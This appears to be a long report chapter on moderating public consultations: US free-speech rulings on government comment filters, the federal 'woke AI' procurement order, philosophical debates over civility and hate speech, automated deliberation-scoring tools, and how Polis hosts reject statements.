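In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2024), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, applied these rules to an automatic filter. Judge Garcia wrote that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, banned "off-topic" comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The NIH lacked the staff to read every comment, so it gave the platforms lists of words, and they hid any comment containing one of them. The lists included "animal", "testing", "cruel", "monkey", "torture" and, until the NIH dropped it during the lawsuit, "PETA", the name of the animal-rights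 group that sued. The filter hid one activist's reply to a picture of a cell infected with the coronavirus: "It's time we had an open conversation about all the animal testing you fund." The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman writes in *Government Agencies Can’t Use Dumb Word Filters to Screen Social Media Comments* that such a list guaranteed countless false positives.

The judges agreed with the NIH that its comment threads were limited public forums and that keeping comments on topic was a permissible goal, but they struck down the filter as an unreasonable way to do it. Many NIH posts showed animals or discussed research on them. Under a photograph of an anaesthetised zebrafish, the filter would have hidden the comment "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel", though the government's lawyer conceded that such comments were on topic there. The NIH had also never defined "off-topic" for the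 public, its moderators or the court.

Garcia also objected that the filter applied to every post regardless of subject. No employee reviewed the hidden comments or regularly reconsidered the list, and commenters usually did not learn that their comments had been hidden. He contrasted this with an earlier case about pornography filters in public libraries, where the Supreme Court had accepted some wrongful blocking partly because a reader could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. The blocked words also came mostly from one side of the argument. The judges thought this made the policy worse, but they did not decide whether the word list amounted to viewpoint discrimination because they had already found the policy unreasonable.

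The ruling does not forbid automatic screening. FIRE (2023), a free-speech organisation, had argued in a brief that automated keyword filtering was itself an unreasonable way to enforce an off-topic rule, but the court objected to this particular filter, which had an undefined standard and no human correction. A language model would fix one defect, since it can classify a remark about animal testing as on-topic under a picture of a laboratory animal. But a host that only instructs the model to "remove off-topic comments" leaves the term as undefined as the NIH did, and what counts as off-topic then depends on the model instead of the moderators. The court also held that a forum meant for dialogue must meet a stricter standard of reasonableness than, say, a football stadium. A consultation exists to collect opinions, so its host should expect at least as much scrutiny. The decision is binding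 only within the D.C. Circuit, though other courts may find it persuasive.

Viewpoint neutrality causes a bigger problem for American government hosts. A rule against intolerance can pass a paired test by protecting refugees and churchgoers alike, and still be unconstitutional. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a law that denied registration to trademarks disparaging any group. The government argued that the law was even-handed, but all eight participating justices voted to strike it down. Both main opinions called it viewpoint discrimination because it allowed people to praise a group but not to demean it. Lower courts have extended this reasoning to public meetings. In *Ison v. Madison Local School District* (2021), another federal appeals court struck down a school board's ban on "abusive" and "antagonistic" comments.

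An American city would therefore take a legal risk by deleting either the "parasites" statement or the polite proposal that Muslims should have no right to speak at public meetings. It could still remove the veiled arson threat, because the First Amendment doesn't protect true threats. It could also remove incitement, which under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) means speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The NIH's guidelines also banned "discriminatory language", but PETA did not challenge that part, so the judges did not rule on it.

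### Neutrality as a purchasing condition

Since July 2025, the US government has also set political conditions on the language models it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models don't slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. As one of its reasons, the order cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which is in effect a failed paired test.

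The order remains in force. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the president's budget director, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. This guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In autumn 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, somewhat softened its own standard contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency cut most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking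 to follow. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a day later a Pentagon official told the department's buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, and supplied contract templates.

Critics say the order does what it claims to prevent. The digital-rights group EFF calls it "heavy-handed censorship" that pushes companies to adopt the administration's ideology. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks that if a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, a threat to withhold contracts could violate the First Amendment. Critics still object to vague terms after the GSA's revision. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people."

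The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sees less danger. In a passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), he considers the order probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, if badly expressed. A government may choose what it buys, as any customer may. But here the government also judges what counts as neutral, and the order names one side's ideas as its example of bias.

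For deliberation tools, the order matters only when a federal agency buys the model, and it covers what the model writes, not what participants submit. A summary that accurately reports a resident's complaint about systemic racism should comply, because the judgement is clearly hers. But the order lists systemic racism among the concepts it objects to, so a cautious vendor might tune its model to avoid the phrase. Vought's guidance allows agencies to ask vendors which outputs their filters restrict, what instructions the system prompt contains, and how the model performed on pairs of political prompts. A city could ask the same questions in its own tender, whether or not it shares the order's politics.

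### Mill, Waldron and the cost of a hearing

American and European law treat the "parasites" statement differently, partly because they rest on different philosophical views of what a society loses by silencing an opinion and what it loses by hearing one.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who suppress an opinion harm themselves. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and they have assumed that they cannot be wrong. Often it is partly true and adds something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite, and their belief becomes what Mill called a "dead dogma". In a town where nearly everyone supports housing refugees, a resident who wants people on the housing waiting list to come first makes the others work out why they disagree.

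Mill set a limit on speech that resembles the Rabat context factor. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the state punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

The best reply to Mill applies his own reasoning to contributions that silence other people. If refugees leave the consultation after reading posts that call them parasites, everyone else loses the refugees' opinions, which on Mill's account is the same kind of loss that censorship causes. A follower of Mill can answer that any majority could make this claim about any view it dislikes, so a host should have evidence that people are leaving before acting on the claim.

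The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues for restricting hate speech in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He wants to protect dignity, meaning a person's standing as an equal member of society. In his view, people need assurance that they can work, shop and speak in public without fighting for that standing each day. Posters and leaflets declaring that a group doesn't belong weaken that assurance and show others who hate the group that they are not alone. Waldron would not protect feelings or beliefs from attack, so he thinks the law should let people ridicule Islam but may stop them from publishing claims that Muslims are unfit to be citizens. He worries most about visible, lasting speech, so the "parasites" statement would presumably trouble him more on a city's official page than in a pub.

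Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that a majority may force its laws on people who oppose them only if those people first had a chance to speak against the laws. In his view, a state that bans racist speech weakens its right to enforce anti-discrimination law against racists. Waldron replied that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a ban reduces it very little if people remain free to make the same point in less vicious terms.

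Dworkin's objection is especially strong in a deliberation, since hosts run deliberations largely to make decisions legitimate. Waldron's reply works well for the "parasites" statement, because its author could resubmit it as "I don't want asylum seekers housed here" without losing anything relevant to the decision. It doesn't work for the proposal to bar Muslims from public meetings, because that proposal is already politely worded and removing the intolerance would remove the opinion too. A host that is legally free to choose has to decide whether the legitimacy of its result depends more on the people who hold such views or on the people those views would exclude.

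### What remains the host's choice

The host still has wide discretion within these limits. It chooses the question, which determines what counts as off topic. It also sets the filter's threshold, which affects how many legitimate contributions are lost for each harmful one caught. The host can often answer, label or hold back a contribution instead of deleting it, and the necessity test favours those options wherever they would work.

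The law places the fewest limits on synthesis. Article 19 protects a person's right to speak but gives her no general right to be included in the summary. The US Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not require officials to listen to members of the public when making policy. A city's report on its own consultation is also likely to count as government speech, which doesn't have to be viewpoint-neutral. As far as the First Amendment is concerned, a city can therefore leave a resident's objection out of its summary, even though it is not allowed to delete the objection itself.

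Some procedures have stricter rules. A US federal agency making a regulation generally has to consider and respond to significant public comments. Courts can set the regulation aside if the agency does not, for example because it relied on an AI summary and missed an important objection.

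## Do civility rules protect deliberation or exclude people from it?

A private host may lawfully insist on calm, reasoned language, and even an American city may ask for it. Political theorists have argued since the 1990s about whether they should. Both sides want the public to hear from people with little power, but they disagree about which silences those people more, civility rules or the hostility that the rules limit.

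### Reasons among equals

Jürgen Habermas ties the legitimacy of a law to the way citizens discuss it. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he treats a norm as valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Carstens and Friess explain in *AI Within Online Discussions* (2024) that rational discussion requires speakers to defend their claims with reasons or revise them when others object. Ideally, participants search for the truth together, and only the better argument persuades them.

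Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, attacks this theory but first sets out its rules, as stated by Habermas's follower Seyla Benhabib. Under these rules, everyone has the same chance to speak, ask questions and open a debate. Everyone may also challenge the topic, the rules and how they are applied. Habermas offers these conditions as an ideal against which to measure real discussions, and doesn't claim that any real discussion meets them.

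None of these rules mentions politeness, and a version Habermas published in 1983 also entitles participants to express their attitudes, desires and needs. Carstens and Friess find a basis for civility elsewhere in his work, in the demand that discussion be free of pressure and repression, since intimidating or disparaging people puts them under pressure. On that basis, a host has good reason to stop an insult that frightens another participant into silence, but much less reason to stop one aimed at the mayor. Because participants also have the right to challenge the rules, a resident who uses the consultation to complain about its moderators is still deliberating, though many hosts would treat her comment as off topic.

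### Who sounds reasonable?

The political scientist Lynn Sanders replied to the theory in "Against Deliberation" (1997). In passages that the civic-studies scholar Peter Levine quotes on his blog, she writes that appeals to deliberation carry connotations of reserve, caution and quiet. She adds that some citizens are better than others at putting their arguments in "rational, reasonable terms", and that these citizens look like good democrats before the discussion begins, while everyone else seems to need improvement.

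Sanders relied partly on research into American juries, where men and people of higher social status tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreman. Jurors all have the same formal right to speak, but this had not given them an equal hearing. She proposed that democrats start with testimony, in which people describe their own experience and perspective without having to present it as a problem everyone shares.

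The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished two kinds of exclusion in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). External exclusion keeps people out of the discussion. Internal exclusion happens when people join it but others don't take them seriously because of how they talk. She blamed this on norms that favor articulate, unemotional and orderly speech, and traced the ideal of dispassionate debate to the "speech culture of white middle-class men". She wanted deliberation to include greeting (openly acknowledging the people one disagrees with), rhetoric and narrative as well as argument.

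Suppose a woman writes to the city with the empty school, "My son did his homework in a bus station for three weeks." Her neighbours learn what waiting for a home does to a child, which they couldn't have learned from the housing statistics, even though she has stated no position and offered no premise. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of the same book, Young also objects to the idea that citizens must put aside their particular affiliations to look for a common good. People in different social positions know different things about a shared problem, so a rule against "divisive" remarks can keep information from the group.

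Scudder (2015) summarises Sanders and Young's shared argument that deliberation favours those already in power if only rational argument counts. The jury research shows that status affects who talks, but not that a rule about tone caused the imbalance. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that inequality limits deliberation even when the procedure looks equal. If they are right, dropping the civility rule won't remove the inequality.

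Young's claim about speech cultures is also risky. She writes that the speech of women, racialised minorities and working-class people often is "or is perceived to be" more emotional. A real difference and a perceived one are different problems. If the difference is real, a rule against emotion burdens these groups directly. If it is mainly perceived, listeners may discount a cleaner's calm argument as readily as an angry one, and the host would do more good by hiding who wrote what.

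### Separate forums and open conflict

In "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990), Nancy Fraser questions whether everyone should deliberate in the same place. She argues that asking people to ignore differences in status usually helps those with higher status, and that style and decorum have historically served as marks of rank. She concludes that subordinated groups need forums of their own, which she calls "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example is the American feminist movement, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" in these settings, then used them in debates with the wider public.

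Fraser argues that these forums give people a place to withdraw and regroup, and prepare them to address the wider public. A consultation could likewise let asylum seekers talk among themselves before the main exchange opens. But if their conclusions never reach the other residents, the city has only separated them from the wider discussion. Fraser concedes that some counterpublics are undemocratic.

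Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, doubts that any procedure could remove power from a debate. She borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that people can follow a rule together only if they already share much of their way of life, and concludes that no procedure is purely neutral. A civility rule would therefore always reflect somebody's idea of what civil means. She also thinks democratic politics should give passions an outlet rather than seek calm for its own sake, because people who find no real contest between political positions may lose interest or direct their anger into conflicts that democratic institutions can't manage.

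Yet Mouffe also draws a line, between an enemy, whom one wants to destroy, and an adversary, whose ideas one fights while accepting the other person's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what it requires. Residents who swear at each other over the cost of the conversion are adversaries, but the one who writes "Drive the lot of them out of town" is treating asylum seekers as enemies. Her boundary therefore lies close to the one between incivility and intolerance, though she would want the host to take responsibility for it as a political decision and not present it as the neutral application of a rule.

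### How the theory made room for stories

Some deliberative democrats think the charge of exclusion rests on a misreading of their theory. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, observes that supporters and opponents alike often reduce the theory to a practice modelled on Habermas's ideal conditions, and traces the charge to that interpretation. Habermas himself distinguished parliaments and courts, which need strict procedures, from the wider public sphere. He described the public sphere as "wild" and wanted to keep it that way because new problems tend to surface there first. A city consultation falls between the two because it invites the whole public but produces a document for a council. That suggests loose rules for what residents may submit and strict ones for how the city handles their submissions.

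Other deliberative democrats accepted much of the criticism and changed the theory. Hejny and Andersen (2016) recount that the classic ideal put consensus first, and that later versions moved from giving reasons towards mutual justification. In 2010 Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors also included self-interest in the theory, so a tenant who writes "I need one of those flats" can be deliberating.

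André Bächtiger and colleagues named the two families of theory in "Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy" (2010). In Type I deliberation, which follows Habermas, participants justify their claims, treat each other with respect and look to the common good. Type II deliberation also admits emotion, storytelling, humour and rhetoric. Bächtiger and colleagues warned that the wider concept could come to include almost any talk, and a host could then no longer tell a good consultation from a shouting match.

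John Dryzek, another deliberative theorist, has a test that deals with much of this problem. He would admit any form of communication that doesn't coerce people and can connect a particular experience to a more general point. The story about the bus station passes because readers can see that other families must be in the same position. A story that exposes a named neighbour's debts to shame him into silence fails. Dryzek also applies the test to formal argument, since an expert can bully people with jargon. He doesn't assume that stories are inherently egalitarian, because some people tell them much better than others.

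### The same dispute in software

Anyone designing a tool to improve debate has to choose which kind of deliberation it recognises. Carstens and Friess cite a 2022 review of 171 publications on AI and online deliberation, which found that most focused on rationality and civility, while equality and reciprocity (whether people respond to each other) got much less attention. More recent work often uses similar standards. For example, *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2026) examined automated measures of interactivity, diversity, rationality and incivility on 3,862 hand-coded comments.

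Carstens and Friess show that automated tools leave out much of the theory. To measure rationality, these tools usually use argument mining, which first identifies the stretches of text that contain an argument and may discard stories, questions and simple expressions of agreement. The sentence about the bus station could be discarded at this step. The software then labels claims and the reasons for them, and predicts how these parts relate. Theorists disagree about what respect requires, but tools for measuring civility mostly look for name-calling and vulgarity.

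Developers usually treat unfairness in such tools as a fault in the data. If a model handles African American English badly because its training text came mostly from white writers, they can collect more varied text. Carstens and Friess accept that this helps, but argue that even a perfectly trained tool would favour people whose education taught them to argue in the approved form. They also expect that if a tool highlights only formal arguments, the people who see this will stop offering anything else. Following the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, they call it "objectionable indifference" when a developer can foresee these effects and disregards them.

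Their paper makes an argument and doesn't estimate how many people such tools put off. The effect of these tools also depends heavily on how a host uses the scores. The method in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) scores contributions so that designers can compare moderation settings, and a low score used this way needn't affect the participant. *AQuA* (Behrendt, 2024) describes a tool that rates a comment on 20 features and combines the ratings into a single score. Each feature's weight reflects how closely experts' labels for it correspond to non-experts' impressions of how deliberative a comment is. If a host ranked comments by that score, any prejudice those non-experts had against stories or anger would influence what everyone else read.

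Removing comments for poor arguments is also harder to justify to participants than removing them for incivility. In *Norm Violations in Online Discourse*, people judged whether a platform should take down comments that broke various norms. They were fairly consistent about breaches of civility but disagreed widely about breaches of epistemic norms, which concern how people support their claims.

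Automated analysis no longer has to leave out Type II deliberation. Puschmann (2026) and three co-authors tested several open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Stories and emotional appeals are hard for a classifier to detect because they often depend on context. They are also rare, so a model that never finds a story will still be right about most comments. But the paper concludes that language models can detect these features reliably. The team then ran the model with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements on 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X.

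Accounts the paper classes as public speakers mostly wrote in a civil, rational and constructive way and appealed to the common good. Other users were more often uncivil, but they also joked more, expressed more negative emotion and responded more to one another. A ranking based only on civility and formal reasons would therefore have favoured the public speakers over the users who interacted more. This supports Young's suspicion about whose style the norms favour, but only for public prominence, since the comparison doesn't cover class or ethnicity. A classifier's effect also depends on how the host uses it, since the same one could help check that stories reach the summary or remove them before anyone writes it.

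### A radical-democratic critique

Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, go further and argue that filters should look for intolerance and hate speech and shouldn't police incivility at all. In their view, elites set the conventions of politeness and then use them to dismiss people who protest being excluded.

One study tested Perspective API, Google's toxicity filter, on more than 1.8 million tweets from Ireland's 2018 abortion debate and more than 6 million from the American debate in 2020. It used word lists to identify incivility and intolerance, and software to infer each user's gender and position on abortion. Perspective responded more to incivility than to intolerance. In both countries, it gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. It caught intolerance mainly when a tweet contained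 an explicit slur, and missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that used humour or a quasi-academic tone.

The higher scores don't prove bias, since women and abortion-rights supporters may simply have sworn more. Oh and Downey's argument doesn't depend on such bias. They regard anger as a tool of people fighting for equality, so even an evenly applied rule against it would fall hardest on those people. But the side with the higher scores in Ireland won the referendum with about two-thirds of the vote. A filter that suppressed angry abortion-rights tweets would therefore have made the majority position less visible, whatever women's standing in Irish politics.

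Oh and Downey's remedy also creates problems. They want filters to consider who is speaking, so that a gay man can use a slur that others use against him. But a host that accepts anonymous statements cannot know a speaker's sexuality, and asking participants to declare it would deter some of them. Oh and Downey also reserve the term "hate speech" for attacks on groups that face systemic discrimination. A host that removed only such attacks would fail a paired test whenever someone demanded that a more advantaged group lose its right to speak.

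### When hostility drives people out

Tolerating incivility can also harm deliberation, and some of the evidence comes from critics of civility rules. Carstens and Friess cite research in which incivility lowered participants' expectations that public deliberation could succeed. They also cite research in which frequent exposure to incivility on social media made it seem normal and worsened perceptions of minorities.

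In surveys, many people say that online abuse makes them participate less. In the Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment 2017*, 27% of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed, and 13% had stopped using a service. In Germany, Geschke, Klaßen and colleagues (2019) found in *#Hass im Netz* that about half of internet users expressed political opinions less often, or joined fewer discussions, because of hate speech. These figures are self-reported, and someone who dislikes online debate for other reasons may still blame the abuse.

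Fewer studies record what people did. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) examined 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of Wikipedia editors in six languages. After receiving a toxic comment, editors were active for between half a day and two days less in the short term, and they were more likely to leave the project. The study measured toxicity with Perspective, which responds strongly to rudeness, so its findings count against the idea that only intolerance does damage. But people leave these comments on a particular editor's page, so the findings may not apply to swearing about a topic, such as a budget, rather than at a person.

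The same amount of abuse can affect some groups more than others. Nadim and Fladmoe (2021), in *Silencing Women?*, used two Norwegian surveys and found that men reported more online harassment, but that targeted women were more likely than targeted men to become cautious about voicing opinions. Abuse can also take up people's time without making them leave. Volunteers who moderate Jewish forums on Reddit told ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, that dealing with hate left them no time to take part in the discussions they had joined for. This is testimony from a few people, but a survey of departures would have missed it because they had stayed.

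*Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* (Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separates tone from substance. It recruited about 2,000 people each in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in samples built to resemble the adult population. Participants saw realistic mock-ups of intolerant social media posts that varied by target (women or LGBT people), tone (civil or uncivil) and type of intolerance (discriminatory, hateful or threatening), in twelve combinations. Participants then said how harmful the post was, whether they would reply, block or report, and how far they supported moderation.

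The conference paper reports predictions but no results. The team expected people to judge discrimination less harshly than hate or threats, and polite intolerance less harshly than rude intolerance. They also expected women and LGBT participants to react more strongly to posts about their own group, whatever the tone. If both predictions about tone hold, a host that relies on ordinary users to report harmful posts will tend to miss polite intolerance that still affects the people it targets. The experiment records what people intend to do after one mock post, so even clear results would be weak evidence of who leaves a real consultation.

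People may dislike hostile posts without wanting them removed. Pradel and colleagues ran two experiments on incivility, intolerance and threats, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, and found only limited demand for moderation of any of them. Removal can also hurt the people it should protect. Gilbert (2023) cites research in which bans reduced hate speech, and other research suggesting that bans may disproportionately affect historically marginalised people.

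The evidence favours a rule based on whom a remark targets. Insults aimed at other participants measurably harm participation, and a host has grounds to stop them even when they contain no intolerance. The case for removing rude remarks about policies, institutions or officials is much weaker, since these seldom drive out other residents and often include a reason.

### Warnings before exclusion

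Experienced moderators seem to care less about any single rude remark than the theoretical dispute suggests. Heitmayer (2026) analyzes interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 forums. Their ideas of good dialogue generally matched the deliberative norms of civility and rationality but departed from equality. They prioritized excluding people who act in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to repair their violations, and accepted that this required treating participants unequally.

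"Norm repair" is an alternative to exclusion, named by analogy with the way speakers fix misunderstandings in conversation. When someone breaks a rule, a moderator issues a warning or a short ban, then gives the person a chance to put things right. The idea comes from *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (Goddard, 2024), a doctoral thesis which found that moderators worried less about violations than about the intentions behind them, and used warnings to find out what those intentions were. Someone who called opponents morons in a bad moment can rewrite the comment and keep the argument, while someone who came to drive others away will usually do it again after a warning.

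This answers part of the exclusion critique, because moderators don't exclude anyone for using the wrong style once. It doesn't answer Fraser or Mouffe. A participant who won't rephrase because she thinks the rule itself is unjust will look much like a troll in a moderator's records. The interviews also give only the moderators' account of their work, and the people they banned might describe it differently.

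Repairing a comment takes time and a second message. Reddit forums have regular members, but a resident may visit a city's consultation once, write two sentences and never return. On a platform such as Polis, which rejects comments without notifying the people who wrote them, she has no chance to repair hers.

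## What do deliberation platforms reject, and who decides?

Polis lets the host decide which statements to reject, and most of the grounds for rejection in its guidance are unrelated to harm. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the platform, advises hosts to screen out gibberish, repetition and statements that contain more than one idea. A host can apply these rules neutrally, but can also use them, knowingly or not, to remove an opinion that nobody would call hateful.

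### How Polis hosts approve statements

The owner of a Polis conversation can approve a statement, reject it or leave it unreviewed. Under strict moderation, the default setting, participants see only approved statements, so an owner who stops checking the queue in effect rejects all later statements. Permissive moderation shows each statement immediately and lets the owner remove it later. The project recommends the strict setting to hosts who embed Polis in their websites, because participants could otherwise put profanity on the page.

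Slow review can hide a statement from participants almost as effectively as rejection. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations, 59 of them strictly moderated. In strictly moderated conversations, few people get to vote on new statements if many participants arrive before the host has reviewed them. If a host rejects a statement that already has votes, Polis ignores those votes when it sorts participants into opinion groups.

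The project justifies screening mainly by the time it saves. Participants vote between 20 and 60 times on average, but a large conversation can contain 1,000 statements or more, and a single line of gibberish may use up thousands of votes. Hosts should therefore reject spam, such as "lol whatever", and anything that repeats an accepted statement. If a statement contains two ideas, a vote wouldn't show which one the voter agreed with, so hosts should reject it and resubmit the parts separately. An owner can't reverse a rejection but can paste the text back in as a new statement.

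Some hosts add stricter rules. The Crowd Wisdom Project, which runs its own Polis site, published a policy in July 2023 that also excludes incivility, off-topic statements and misinformation. Participants may appeal, but Polis doesn't notify them of rejections. Most people see only some of the statements in a large conversation, so someone whose statement was rejected might reasonably assume that others were voting on it.

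### Seed statements

Early participants first vote on seed statements written by the host. In *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a facilitator who writes as nodescription says people infer from these statements what they have permission to say. A host who wants informal or mischievous contributions should include some among the seeds, and leave gaps in the range of views for participants to fill.

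The organisers of a Canadian consultation on electoral reform took their seed statements from MPs' reports on town hall meetings, according to mydem0cracy.ca's *Methodology*. A view that no MP had written down was therefore missing at the start, though participants could add it if the organisers approved.

Members of Austria's national climate assembly used seed statements differently, to get feedback on draft policies from thousands of Austrians. In *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, Barry suggests that hosts consider switching off participants' own statements when a text is nearly final. The host then has nothing to reject, and the data don't show what participants would have added.

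Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* why hosts rarely do without seeds. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules using methods from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. The final version started with 21 seeds, seven of them inspired by rules Anthropic already used.

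Huang and colleagues think these seeds made little difference, because the pool grew to 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Their argument is more convincing for votes than for the statements participants wrote. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available, before they could add one, so the first people to write had read little except seeds.

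### Deliberation.io, Decidim and live discussion

Deliberation.io relies partly on limits that apply to everyone. Enríquez and colleagues report that it caps contributions, has no replies, and checks identities while allowing pseudonyms. These limits can prevent some abuse before anyone has to judge what a contribution means. A community can also adapt and audit the AI modules.

Decidim has a trainable spam detector and also gives organisations that use the platform a say in its development. A resident who knows only that her city uses Decidim or deliberation.io therefore knows little about which contributions the city will hide, and has to find the city's own rules.

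In live discussion, time often limits which views are heard. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Enríquez et al., 2026) reports that the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform had hosted over 30,000 people by December 2025, typically in rooms of 8 to 15. The paper describes the platform's automated turn-taking and timed agendas, which stop confident speakers from dominating. But the agenda may move on before a hesitant participant voices an unpopular opinion, and that opinion won't appear in any list of rejected statements.

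### How many statements disappear

Where hosts or researchers have published counts, moderators rejected between a third and three quarters of statements. The counts in the table's first two rows come from *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024), which used Polis's open data.

| Deliberation | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
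| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2018 | 896 | 607 | 289 (32%) | No breakdown |
| Four New Zealand conversations | 752 | 458 | 294 (39%) | No breakdown |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,127 | 275 | About 852 (76%) | Grounds listed, without a count for each |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 3,940 ideas reported | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Huang and colleagues removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, irrelevant, hateful or offensive, or too badly phrased to understand. They give only a total, so a reader can't tell how many hateful statements they removed. Where they could, they preferred to rewrite a statement rather than remove it, turning "Never sexually harass" into "The AI should never sexually harass users." The 275 remaining statements therefore include some that the researchers edited.

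The second Bowling Green consultation, What Could BG Be?, asked residents what they wanted their county to be like in 25 years. Over 33 days, 7,890 people cast more than a million votes, according to Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the results. The consultation produced 3,940 ideas, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. It ran on Polis, and Jigsaw supplied the AI that sorted and summarised the ideas.

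Polygraph's report omits the number of rejected statements and the reasons for rejecting them. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, a guide based on the project, tells hosts to ask their platform partner how to keep out bad actors. Polygraph promised to release the full data set, so outsiders may be able to count the rejections, but they probably won't be able to learn the reasons.

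It is also unclear whether the 3,940 ideas include rejected ones. After the 2018 consultation, *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* said residents had submitted "over 600 statements", which matches the 607 that moderators accepted, not the 896 that people wrote. Huang and colleagues also give the accepted count as the submitted count when they write in their results that participants submitted 275 statements. Someone who read only those sentences would not know that moderators had rejected any statements.

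*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used a larger collection of Polis data and kept only the statements that Polis had marked for inclusion. This removed roughly half of each conversation it used, but that share is not a rejection rate because the removed statements included ones nobody had voted on as well as off-topic and inappropriate ones.

### Duplicate, off topic, unclear

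A host who rejects a hateful statement means to keep the view out, but a host who rejects a duplicate expects the view to remain in the earlier statement. The second author loses nothing if she would be equally happy to vote for the first author's wording.

The Computational Democracy Project's own example may not pass that test. If a host has accepted "We need better traffic management", the guide advises rejecting "Traffic management has been really bad". The second statement criticises whoever has been managing the traffic but doesn't call for improvement. A resident could easily agree with it and still want the city to spend its money elsewhere. The guide does tell hosts to keep both statements when they differ subtly in meaning, but the moderator has to notice the difference.

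This rule favours whoever writes first, and the host's seed statements come first. Suppose the city with the empty school seeds its consultation with "The city should consider the needs of existing residents." A moderator could reject "House the people on the waiting list before any refugees" as a repetition, and opponents of refugee housing would have only the host's milder statement to vote for. Polis has no reply button, so a participant who wants to rebut a statement must submit another on the same subject, which a hurried moderator may mistake for a duplicate.

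Moderators have good reason to remove duplicate statements, since doing so may bring more attention to unusual opinions. Small and colleagues found duplicates much more common than off-topic statements, and warn that participants may tire and leave before they reach a rarer subject. They add that many similar statements on one issue give it extra weight when Polis maps opinion, which people could exploit to entrench a divisive issue and crowd out new ideas.

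Rejecting statements as off topic is riskier, because the host wrote the question and may mistake a challenge to its framing for an irrelevant statement. Barry recounts that Taiwan's consultation on Uber began with assumptions about regulating Uber and widened to include the existing taxi industry. A moderator who kept strictly to the original subject could have deleted the statements that widened it.

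Huang and colleagues rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their model had no way to report anything. This was a reasonable judgement about what they could train. But whether an AI system should inform on its users is controversial, and rejecting the statement removed a chance to learn how many Americans think it should.

A host who followed the guide's rule against combining ideas would reject the resident's statement, "We keep hearing we owe newcomers a home. House the people on the waiting list first," and resubmit it as two. The second sentence could stand as it is, but the host would have to decide what the first one claims. "We don't owe newcomers a home" is harsher than what she wrote, and "People keep saying we owe newcomers a home" is so weak that almost anyone could agree with it. Her original statement would count as a rejection in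 the data even if both halves went to a vote, so rejection counts can also exaggerate how many views a host removed.

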